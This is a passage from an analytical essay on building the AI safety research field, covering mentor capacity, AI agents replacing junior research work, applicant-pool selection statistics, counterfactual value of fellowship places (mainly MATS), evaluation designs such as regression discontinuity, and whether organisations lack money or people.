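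There may also be more experienced people than employers think. Zurek wrote that organisers in the effective altruism movement were almost the only pool of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. A reader pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed such people for decades. Zurek agreed that they exist but said that they are hard to find, which suggests that part of the shortage comes from where employers look.

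### What AI agents do to junior research jobs

A junior researcher traditionally makes up for some of the mentor's time by writing code and running experiments. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help, can now do much of this work. Teichman's interviewees already expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They thought research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones, would become more valuable. They also said that senior engineers used AI tools better than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite.

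In late 2025, technical organisations still mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most of these organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked whether MATS's similar forecasts from 2024 had proved accurate, Teichman said that nobody had formally checked.

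The change seems to have come quickly, at least for junior work. In July 2026 The Information reported that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce, and that Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

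Newer figures that OpenAI published in November show that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

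People still do most of the choosing and checking. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgement, and in September OpenAI said that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required greater expertise. Such checking is hard for a beginner who doesn't yet know what a wrong answer looks like.

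Judgement may not stay a human speciality for long, however. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that their advantage in ideas would last. A junior who spends five years developing research taste is therefore also taking a risk.

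OpenAI is also an unusual employer. Its median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October at list prices, which would come to $120,000 over a ten-week fellowship. For a small non-profit, a junior researcher may remain cheaper than agents for some time, at least for work that needs agents on this scale.

AI agents could raise or lower the number of juniors a mentor can take. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If a fellow can get the same help from an agent, the mentor has more time for another fellow. But the mentor could instead spend that time supervising agents. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would, hypothetically, give up 40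 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

The longer-term effect depends on how juniors learn. If they develop judgement by running routine experiments, and agents take over that work, fewer may become good enough to mentor others. In the earlier example with *k* = 2 and *d* = 0.1, a fall in *s* from 10 to 5 percent would stop the number of mentors from growing. But agents let a beginner try more ideas in a summer and see more of them fail, which could teach judgement faster than writing the code by hand.

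## Large applicant pools as a search for exceptional researchers

If mentor time limits the number of places, another thousand applicants won't raise the number of people trained, but they might change who gets trained. Suppose a handful of researchers will produce most of a field's useful results, and nobody knows in advance who they are. The field could then reasonably attract far more applicants than it can place, even though it would have to reject most of them, because each one is another chance to find one of these researchers.

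Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, comes close to this argument in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd says there are "always going to be jobs for the best people" in AI safety, and that hiring managers have money but can't find applicants who meet their standards. He calls a few MATS fellows prodigies and says MATS's main job with them is to "get out of their way". The funder Coefficient Giving is also looking for "exceptional people" through *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of AI safety initiatives.

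80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) gives the clearest argument for using large applicant pools to find exceptional people. It recommends "investing a great deal in advertising and selection" in fields such as science, where a few people produce much of the output and employers can partly predict who they will be. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS advertised in 2023 on Twitter and through a popular AI safety educator's YouTube and TikTok channels, although it expected the average applicant to be weaker as a result. That makes sense for a programme that values the quality of its best applicants more than the average.

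In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya gives a different reason for recruiting. Asya works on a Coefficient Giving team that gave away over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. The argument is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career in the field almost doubles their own lifetime impact. The friend doesn't have to be exceptional but does have to find a place in the field, so the argument doesn't support attracting people whom every programme will reject.

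### How much better the best applicant gets

A programme with one place and a perfect ranking of its applicants would admit the best one. If ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of 100 applicants will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean.) The average rises to 3.24 for the best of 1,000 and 3.85 for the best of 10,000, so expanding the pool from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61 standard deviations.

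Research output may be much more unequal than a bell curve would predict. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum output of 1, the share of people who produce more than *x* is *x*^(−*a*), and a smaller *a* means more inequality. In a pool of *n* people, about *n* × *x*^(−*a*) produce more than *x*. That number is one when *x* = *n*^(1/*a*), so the best person's output grows roughly as *n*^(1/*a*). If *a* is 2, the best person in a pool ten times as large produces about 3.2 times as much.

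| Applicants | Best applicant, normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Best applicant, Pareto with *a* = 3 (multiples of average output) | Best applicant, Pareto with *a* = 2 (multiples of average output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.0 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 19 | 89 |

Some evidence supports the Pareto columns. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimated individual researchers' productivity and found exponents of about 2 to 3 among the top 20 percent and the top 1 percent. But *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, fitted researchers' productivity better than power laws such as the Pareto. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, going from 100 to 1,000 applicants roughly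 doubles the best person's output, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by a smaller factor.

Output that follows a log-normal distribution can also be spread almost evenly among people. In simulations by a commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the top 1 percent produced 9.5 percent of the total when the logarithm of output had a variance of 1, but only 2.2 percent when the variance was 0.1. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (2018) found that output among Italian professors was highly unequal on average, but much more so in some fields than in others. These studies measured academic research in general, so the right column for AI safety is a guess.

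Searching for exceptional researchers may also help less than the large differences in past output suggest. Lottery winnings are very unequal, but nobody can improve the result by choosing better ticket-holders. Citations depend partly on luck and partly on researchers' habit of citing already well-known papers, so a scientist with a hundred times as many citations as another may be only slightly better. 80,000 Hours concludes that future output will probably still differ greatly between people in some important fields, but less than past records suggest.

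The calculations also assume that new applicants are as good as the old ones. Suppose wider advertising brings in 1,000 people whose average ability is one standard deviation lower. If ability follows a bell curve, this group would include only as many people at least three standard deviations above the original average as 23 ordinary applicants would. Advertising to a few well-chosen groups could therefore find more exceptional people than a popular video would.

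### When assessment is imperfect

Real programmes can't rank applicants perfectly. Let *r* be the correlation between a programme's assessment and later performance, where 0 means the assessment is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Let *i* be the selection intensity, which is how far the average accepted applicant's score is above the mean, in standard deviations. Then:

average gain in performance = *r* × *i*

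If a programme accepts 10 percent of applicants, *i* is 1.76. It rises to 2.06 at 5 percent and 2.34 at 2.5 percent. At *r* = 0.4, doubling the pool so that the acceptance rate falls from 10 to 5 percent improves the average fellow by about 0.12 standard deviations.

The effect is larger when a programme is looking for one exceptional researcher. If scores correlate with actual performance at *r* = 0.4, the top-scoring applicant out of 10,000 will on average perform 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A programme that could assess people perfectly would do as well with ten applicants.

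Whether a programme should look for more applicants or assess them better depends on how selective it already is:

| Current acceptance rate | Gain from doubling the pool at *r* = 0.4 | Gain from raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 2.5% | 0.10 | 0.23 |

At an acceptance rate of 20 percent, doubling the applicant pool helps about as much as improving assessment enough to raise *r* by 0.1. A governance programme with barely enough suitable applicants should probably advertise, while one that already rejects 95 percent of applicants would gain about twice as much from the better assessment as from doubling the pool. This comparison leaves out the money and effort required, and raising *r* by 0.1 may be much harder than doubling the pool.

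More applicants can also make assessment worse. Reviewers with twice as many forms have half as long for each, and some hiring managers already spend as little as 30 seconds on a CV. In the example where a pool with a 10 percent acceptance rate doubles, a fall in *r* from 0.40 to 0.34 would cancel the gain. AI-written applications also make assessment harder. One recruiter in AI safety met applicants who could not talk about the experience listed on their CVs.

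### How well applications predict research

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well applications predict fellows' performance, as rated by their mentors on skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In three cohorts, application information explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. The square roots of these figures give correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. MATS summarises the result as less than 25 percent, although two of the three figures are higher.

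These correlations could be too high, because MATS tested its model on the same 55 to 67 fellows it used to fit the model. With 67 fellows, a model built from seven useless predictors would, on average, seem to explain about 11 percent of the variation.

These correlations could also be too low, because mentors rated only the people who got in. If a score correlates at 0.6 with performance among all applicants, and a programme accepts the top tenth by that score, the correlation among those accepted will be only about 0.3, because their scores are similar. An *r* of 0.4 is plausible for MATS, but these data are too limited for a precise estimate.

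The coding test did worse than the rest of the application. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Yet among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. MATS takes this as strong evidence against using the test to select people, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had another strength that impressed a mentor, which would hide some of the test's value. Still, a programme would want some positive evidence before asking a thousand people to take a two-hour test.

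Tests that resemble research are a natural alternative. Kidd's favourite selection method is a task set by the mentor, such as the ten-hour research exercise that Neel Nanda gives applicants. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that a test of research judgement was about as good as the composite score at predicting which applicants mentors would rank, and that the test and the composite score were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Combining two unrelated measures can predict performance much better than using either alone. If each had a correlation of 0.3 with performance, their average would have a correlation of 0.42.

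MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding any single signal to the composite did not substantially improve its predictions of mentors' rankings. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, also from MATS, found no relationship between the composite and scores on an outside work test among the 87 people who took it. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, though, so their composites varied little.

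Publication is easier to predict. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model based on applications was used to score fellows. When a fellow who later published was compared with one who did not, the one who published had the higher score 72 to 78 percent of the time. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was whether the person had published before. A publication record helps identify people who will write papers, but it is less useful for finding talented people who have not yet published, whom a wide search is supposed to reach.

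Selection is difficult in other fields as well. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, studied five American emergency-medicine training programmes and found that the factors used to choose doctors did not correlate with their performance as interns. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a similar failure at a student group's fellowship. That fellowship admitted most applicants to some of its cohorts, so a narrow range of scores among those admitted is a less convincing explanation there, but each cohort was tiny.

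The most encouraging evidence comes from the extremes. 80,000 Hours notes that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, predict later publications. Commenters on *How much does performance differ between people* discuss a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions given the highest rating, 55 percent succeeded commercially, compared with none of those given the lowest. Assessors may therefore be able to spot some outstanding people even if they can't rank the merely good ones. MATS, however, describes ranking within the top fifth of its own applications as largely guesswork.

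In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, AI safety researcher LawrenceC gives examples of talent that assessors missed. OpenAI rejected LawrenceC for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. LawrenceC also collected one senior researcher's early and later opinions of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

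### Did MATS's larger pools produce better fellows?

MATS's applicant pool grew from 878 people to 2,210 over four cohorts, according to its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. In the first three cohorts, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher did not clearly rise. Mentors had not yet rated the fourth cohort when MATS did the analysis.

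This is only weak evidence against the search argument. The programme grew along with the applicant pool, so it did not become steadily more selective. In the first three rated cohorts for which MATS gives these numbers, about 12, 8 and 13 percent of applicants who took the coding test passed the mentors' bar. Even the fall from 12 to 8 percent would raise average performance by less than 0.1 standard deviations at *r* = 0.4, which is too small to detect in about a hundred ratings. Mentors may also rate fellows relative to one another, in which case the average rating would stay at about 7 however good the cohort was.

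MATS (2026) concludes that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the scoring rules do. Stable ratings can't establish this, because they could equally result from assessment too noisy to show the effect of a better pool or a new scoring rule.

### What the search costs

Applicants bear most of the burden. Yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS: 4 on the general application, 13 on applications to particular streams, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test. The Astra application took 17.5 hours, including the same coding test, and the other programmes took between 3 and 9 hours each.

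These times give a rough estimate of the hours applicants spent on MATS's summer 2026 round. If all 2,203 applicants spent 4 hours, the 804 who reached the mentors spent another 15, and the 519 who attracted interest from a stream spent 3 more, the total would be about 22,000 hours, or 178 per offer. That is a little under half the time that 126 fellows would work in a ten-week programme. Yeedrag may have been unusually thorough, and not all of the time was wasted, since they reused much of their MATS application elsewhere and found ERA's interview questions valuable in themselves.

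The search may still be worthwhile. Suppose a programme with 100 places doubles its pool from 1,000 to 2,000 applicants, the new applicants are as good as the old ones, and *r* is 0.4. If each new applicant spends ten hours applying, that adds 10,000 hours. If output is log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 in its logarithm, the fellows will be about 13 percent more productive. Even if they each work in the field for only one year of 2,000 hours, the gain is equivalent to 26,000 hours of work. With a standard deviation of 0.5, which is closer to that of ordinary jobs, the gain is about 12,600 hours, only slightly more than the time spent applying. If the new applicants are much weaker, there may be almost no gain.

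Advertising gets the programme better fellows but takes up applicants' time, so the programme has an incentive to advertise more than it should. Rejection also discourages people. Kidd calls it "deeply unfortunate" if many people turn away from AI safety because they can't break in. Losing them also harms the search, since the programme will have misjudged some of those who leave.

Such mistakes would be common. An applicant whose research ability is three standard deviations above the mean is better than about 99.9 percent of the pool. If the programme accepts the top 5 percent by score and *r* is 0.4, this applicant has only a 31 percent chance of getting in. Applying to three such programmes raises the chance of at least one offer to 68 percent if their mistakes are independent, so persistence matters even for exceptional researchers.

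Pivotal encourages applicants to treat an application as a bet, and offers a calculator for it. In simplified form:

expected value = *p* × (*F* + *V* − *C*) + *I* − *T*

Here *p* is the chance of acceptance, *F* the financial value of the fellowship, *V* its other benefits, *C* the income the person would otherwise earn, *I* the value of what they learn from applying, and *T* the cost of their time. In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate has a 2 percent chance of acceptance, *F* is £7,500, *V* is £8,000 and *C* is £3,000. The expected gain from the fellowship is £250. Adding £10 for what the undergraduate learns and subtracting £80 for four hours of work leaves £180.

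A professional with a 10 percent chance can fare worse. In Pivotal's second example, *F* is again £7,500, but *V* is £10,000, *C* is £16,000, and three hours of work cost £180. The result is a loss of £20, or a gain of £40 if the person finishes in two hours. Short applications therefore make a large difference to people with good jobs, who are also the experienced candidates many employers want.

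The calculator is useful for an individual but can't show whether the field needs more applicants, because much of what a successful applicant gains would otherwise have gone to someone else. Its result also depends heavily on *V*, which each applicant has to guess. A reader of Pivotal's post objected that applying often takes job seekers' time from other applications rather than from their free time, and that repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal replied that applicants can account for this by assigning a higher value to their hours.

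### Getting more from rejected applicants

A programme can recoup some of the effort it spends on its search by referring near misses to programmes with spare places and by keeping in touch with the people it rejects. Horizon, which prepares people for technology policy work, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists of promising candidates. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It puts near misses on a waiting list and encourages overqualified applicants to teach.

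More ambitious proposals include a single profile for applying to many programmes, and an event where the strongest rejected candidates meet organisations that have room. A shared database of applicants is in development and could spare people from repeating the same forms and tests, although data-protection law may restrict what programmes can pass on.

A database that recorded failures as well as near misses could make the search worse. The applicant with a 31 percent chance at each of three programmes has a 68 percent chance overall only if the programmes judge independently. If all three rely on the same score, the overall chance is 31 percent. Sharing recommendations and completed work tests, and letting each programme make its own judgement, would be safer.

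Rejected applicants could also help to measure *r*. If a programme tracked accepted and rejected applicants for two years, it could test how well its scores predicted research across a much wider range of ability than among fellows alone, though it would have to allow for any benefit of the fellowship itself. As of 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, had published such a comparison.

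## What one more entrant adds to AI safety

Two programs with the same acceptance rate can differ in whether a strong new applicant displaces someone else. Suppose two fellowships each receive 2,000 applications and admit 60 people, or 3 percent. The first has a fixed 60 places. The second planned for 59 fellows but added a place because 60 applicants met its standard. A strong new applicant would take someone else's place at the first fellowship but not at the second. If 2,000 unqualified people also applied to each, both acceptance rates would halve, but a strong entrant would add as much as before.

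Invented numbers can illustrate how much the cases differ. Suppose the entrant, given a place, would produce 100 points of value in a year of AI safety research, and the runner-up would produce 95 in the same place. Without the place, either would do other work worth 40 points. Yeedrag's seven applications took about 61 hours, or 3 percent of a working year, so someone in the 40-point job would lose about 1 point by spending that long applying.

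### Three things that can happen to an entrant

If the number of places is fixed, the entrant produces 100 points and the runner-up goes back to work worth 40. Without the entrant, the runner-up would have produced 95 and the entrant 40. The difference is 5 points, or 4 after the cost of applying. In general:

counterfactual value = (*E* − *e*) − (*R* − *r*) − *T*

*E* and *R* are what the entrant and the runner-up produce with the place, *e* and *r* are what they produce without it, and *T* is what is lost by applying. The place does the most good when it goes to the person whose output it raises more, who may not be the better researcher. Before subtracting *T*, taking the place would lose 15 points if the entrant's other work were worth 60 points instead of 40, and would gain 35 if it were worth only 10.

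Near the cut-off, an entrant is usually only slightly better than the person they displace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated hiring rounds with a log-normal distribution of ability and found that the gap between the 10th and 11th best applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the best two. An outstanding entrant also displaces the last person admitted, because everyone ranked below the entrant moves down one position. If the last place would otherwise go to someone who would produce 95 points, an entrant who would produce 300 adds 205. When the number of places is fixed, a borderline entrant therefore adds almost nothing to the field, but an exceptional one can add much more if the programme recognises their ability.

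The runner-up may also get into another programme and displace someone there. If the last person displaced in this chain would have produced 80 points in an equally good place, the field gains 20 points rather than 5, before subtracting the effort of applying. If the chain ends at one of the places that would have stayed empty, nobody is left without a place.

In the second case, the entrant causes a programme to create a place. The gain is then 100 − 40 − 1 = 59 points, minus what the funder's money and the mentor's time could have achieved elsewhere. MATS gave each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel.

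Programmes sometimes expand because of who applies. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organisers liked the range and quality of the applicants so much that they made room for more, though they still turned away some they wanted. A three-day workshop can add places more easily than a fellowship that needs a mentor for every project.

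Few applicants know whether they would create a place or displace the runner-up. If a successful entrant has a one-in-ten chance of creating a place, the expected value is 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.5 points, more than double the 4 points when places are fixed.

Most applicants get no place at all, and what they add depends on what they do next:

| What happens | Calculation | Points added |
|---|---|---|
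| Takes a fixed place | (100 − 40) − (95 − 40) − 1 | 4 |
| Causes a new place | 100 − 40 − 1 | 59, less the cost of the place |
| Rejected, leaves for their other work | 40 − 40 − 1 | −1 |
| Rejected, does independent research worth 50 | 50 − 40 − 1 | 9 |
| Rejected, uses the knowledge in another job, now worth 45 | 45 − 40 − 1 | 4 |

Independent research doesn't displace anyone, but it can easily go wrong without a mentor. If it were worth 20 points, the person would have done 21 points better by staying in their old job. A software engineer who learns to test AI systems while applying, and then does that work for an ordinary employer, might add as much as someone who narrowly wins one of a fixed number of places.

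These small numbers add up because so many applicants are rejected. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places. Compared with having no programme, the 100 fellows add 5,900 points before the programme's costs. The 1,900 rejected applicants lose 1,900 points in total if they all go back to their old work, but gain 7,600 if each adds 4. What happens to rejected applicants could therefore matter as much as what happens to fellows.

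### Whether the bar has risen

In a comment under *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a Pivotal organiser guessed that the bar for the last person admitted had stayed roughly the same because places had grown along with interest, though the very best applicants had probably become more exceptional. If places had stayed fixed while the pool of good applicants grew, the last person admitted would have had to be better each year.

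Mentors' ratings of fellows at MATS are also roughly level. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the lower quartile, the rating that a quarter of fellows fell below, which says more about the weakest fellows than the average does. It rose slightly over four cohorts, from 6.38 out of 10 to 6.50, 6.56 and 6.75, but different mentors rated different people and may not all look for the same things. People who know MATS well disagree about whether its typical fellow has improved, partly because some care about skill at running experiments and others about understanding AI strategy.

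The ratings also predate the jump in applications for summer 2026. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, none of the four rated cohorts drew more than 1,454 completed applications.

If the bar really has stayed the same, places have grown about as fast as the number of people who meet it. The field therefore resembles the fellowship with 60 desks less over several years than it does in any single round. This doesn't show that applicants caused the growth. Funders may have paid for more places for other reasons, and those places may then have attracted the applicants.

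### What alumni do afterwards

MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that about 80 percent worked in AI safety. Around 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside their explicit safety teams.

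Clay calls the 80 percent figure directional. The sample contains only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it. It also includes some people who were still on a fellowship. Clay worked quickly and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. In the sample, 11.1 percent went on to another fellowship rather than straight into a job. The figure was 6.9 percent for MATS and 20.2 percent for ERA.

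Over 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Fellows spend four months on projects with the company's researchers, so the fellowship also serves as a long job trial and may well help Anthropic choose better people. But if the company would have filled the same number of posts anyway, the hires don't show that the field grew.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, counts a placement as growth only if the person would not have entered the field without the programme and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. An 80 percent placement rate is not enough to tell whether either condition was met. If 75 percent of the same people would have entered AI safety anyway, the programme raised the share who entered by 5 percentage points. If only 20 percent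 would have, the increase was 60 points.

Programmes mostly address the first condition by asking alumni. In a MATS survey with a 46 percent response rate, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is hard to interpret because "possibly" can express a lot of doubt. Thirty percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people willing to work unpaid may still be unable to find a mentor without the programme.

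Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers faster. In the same survey, 14 percent of respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10 percent said by more than six. The value of starting sooner also depends on who else would have done the work. In the earlier example, starting a job six months sooner adds 30 points if the job would have been vacant, but only 2.5 if the 95-point runner-up would have been doing it.

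A later survey asked alumni what they credited MATS with, and 123 people answered. According to MATS, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more productive wherever they work, but a stronger CV may only move them ahead of an equally good competitor. A reliable reference can also help an employer avoid a bad choice. MATS treats these answers as an upper bound on its effect because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply.

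A few alumni may account for much of the benefit. When MATS asked alumni about other effects of the programme, one answer concerned Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it would not exist without MATS. If he is right, one place on the programme led to jobs for many other people, which an average placement rate does not count.

### What happens to people who are turned away

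After Thomas-Walters pointed out the lack of published follow-ups of rejected applicants, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS's impact in detail several times, but the funder has not published the results.

The closest thing to a follow-up is MATS's data on the 567 people in its summer 2026 pool who had applied before. Mentors ranked them more often than first-time applicants, but the gap was narrower among those who reached the mentors on the empirical track, where 25.9 percent of repeat applicants were ranked against 14.6 percent of first-timers. MATS did not record which cohort they had applied to before or how far they had got, so the data can't show whether near misses improve. One previous cohort alone drew 1,454 applications, so most earlier applicants did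 not reapply. Some had been accepted, and the rest may have found jobs, joined other programmes or given up.

After taking a second look at a few of the people it had rejected from a 2024 course, BlueDot Impact concluded in its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that it had probably missed good participants. Reviewers' ratings did little to separate strong participants from the rest. They had given only a neutral rating to 20 percent of those who turned out to be strong, and to 25 percent of everyone on the course.

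### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

A programme could learn more by comparing the last people it admitted with the first people it turned away. If assessment is noisy, these two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. Thomas-Walters proposes this method, called regression discontinuity, which researchers have already used to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

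Programmes already hold the application scores. Eighteen months after the admissions decision, a researcher could check LinkedIn and conference proceedings, without a survey, to see which applicants work full-time on AI safety and which have published. The programme would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data this way. Kidd's critics in the discussion also want the definitions of these outcomes published in advance, so that a programme can't choose ones that make it look good, and the person classifying careers should not know who got in.

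Some near misses will get in later, when others decline their offers. The estimate has to allow for this:

effect of a place = (*W*₁ − *W*₀) / (*A*₁ − *A*₀)

*W*₁ and *W*₀ are the shares of applicants working in AI safety just above and just below the cut-off, and *A*₁ and *A*₀ are the shares who took part in the programme. If 70 percent of those just above the cut-off and 50 percent of those just below it work in the field, the difference is 20 percentage points. If everyone just above the cut-off took part, but only a fifth of those just below it did, the programme's effect is 20 / 0.8, or 25 percentage points. When near misses join other fellowships, the study measures what this programme adds beyond those fellowships.

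The line between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list, whom mentors had also approved, is a better cut-off than MATS's composite score. The composite score determines who reaches the mentors, but the lowest scorers who get through in the ordinary way hardly ever win a place, so just clearing that cut-off changes little. The share of applicants whom mentors ranked doesn't jump cleanly at a higher score either. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the empirical applicants who reached the mentors into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 30 percent of the third-lowest tenth, 2 percent of the next and 38 percent of the top tenth.

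Even these groups are small. If about half of each group would work in AI safety anyway, a simple comparison of 126 people with 63 could reliably detect only an effect of about 22 percentage points. Combining four cohorts of that size would lower this threshold to about 11 points. Looking only at people very close to the line would require still more data, which is why Thomas-Walters wants several programmes to pool theirs.

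Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that the comparison misses the participants who have the most impact. In their experience, the best three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and none of those three would be near the cut-off. When another reader raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, and that a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know about the people at the margin. This answers the funder's question about expansion, but not whether the programme should exist, which depends on everyone in it.

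Admitting some applicants by lottery would give stronger evidence, and the lottery could include people well above the bar. Kidd's main objection is that MATS's mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows. He also thinks the field can't accept weaker cohorts or wait 6 to 18 months for results. The study of past applicants avoids the first two problems because it doesn't change who is admitted, and for older cohorts enough time has already passed.

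Neither design tests the second condition, that nobody equally good would have filled the role. Competition for jobs could therefore make a programme look better than it is. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 100 jobs. Without the programme, each group would get 50. With it, the fellows get 70 and the near misses 30. The measured effect would be 40 percentage points, even though the number of people working in the field had not changed. Testing this condition would require asking employers, when they hire a fellow, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.

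## How to tell whether people or money is the limiting input

An organisation can find out whether it is talent-constrained or funding-constrained by asking what it would do with an extra $100,000 or an extra suitable person, and which would change its work more. The $100,000 is roughly the annual cost of one junior researcher, so the sum should be larger for a senior post.

### Three invented organisations

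Suppose three research organisations each employ ten researchers at $100,000 a year. Adding a budget to the earlier formula for mentor capacity gives the number each can employ:

researchers employed = min(*B*/*c*, *N*, *kM*)

*B* is the organization's budget for researchers, *c* is the cost of one researcher, and *N* is the number of suitable people willing to work there, including current staff. *M* is the number of managers, and *k* is the number of researchers each manager can supervise, set here at five.

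| Organisation | Can pay (*B*/*c*) | Suitable people (*N*) | Can supervise (*kM*) | Employs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 10 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Short of candidates | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Short of managers | 16 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

An extra $100,000 would let the first organisation hire an eleventh researcher. Another suitable candidate wouldn't help, because the organisation already has four it can't afford to hire. More money wouldn't help the second organisation, which already has $600,000 it can't spend, but one more suitable candidate would let it hire an eleventh researcher.

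The third organisation gains nothing from either. It has $600,000 to spare and four suitable people waiting, but its two managers have no time to supervise them. If it spends $100,000 on a third manager, it can still pay 15 researchers and can now supervise 15, so it can hire all four. Its director could truthfully say that the organisation has money and is short of people, but a junior researcher who applied because of that remark would be wasting their time. Anyone using the test therefore has to run it separately for each role.

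Real organisations have more options. The second could raise its pay or search more widely, and the third could train one of its researchers to manage. In its 2015 article on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours accepted that money can always buy some progress, but argued that in some fields this progress is slow and expensive. The answer also depends on the period, because employers usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone choosing what to study needs to know what employers will lack in five to twenty years.

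### Vacancies, applicants and the "talent gap" argument

Few organisations publish an answer to this test, so outsiders look for indirect signs. A post vacant for months suggests an organisation like the second one, but the employer may be offering too little or holding out for an ideal candidate. The third organisation might advertise no research posts, even though it has money and work for four more researchers. A failed search is better evidence than a long vacancy. lukeprog (2026), a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the funder routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned.

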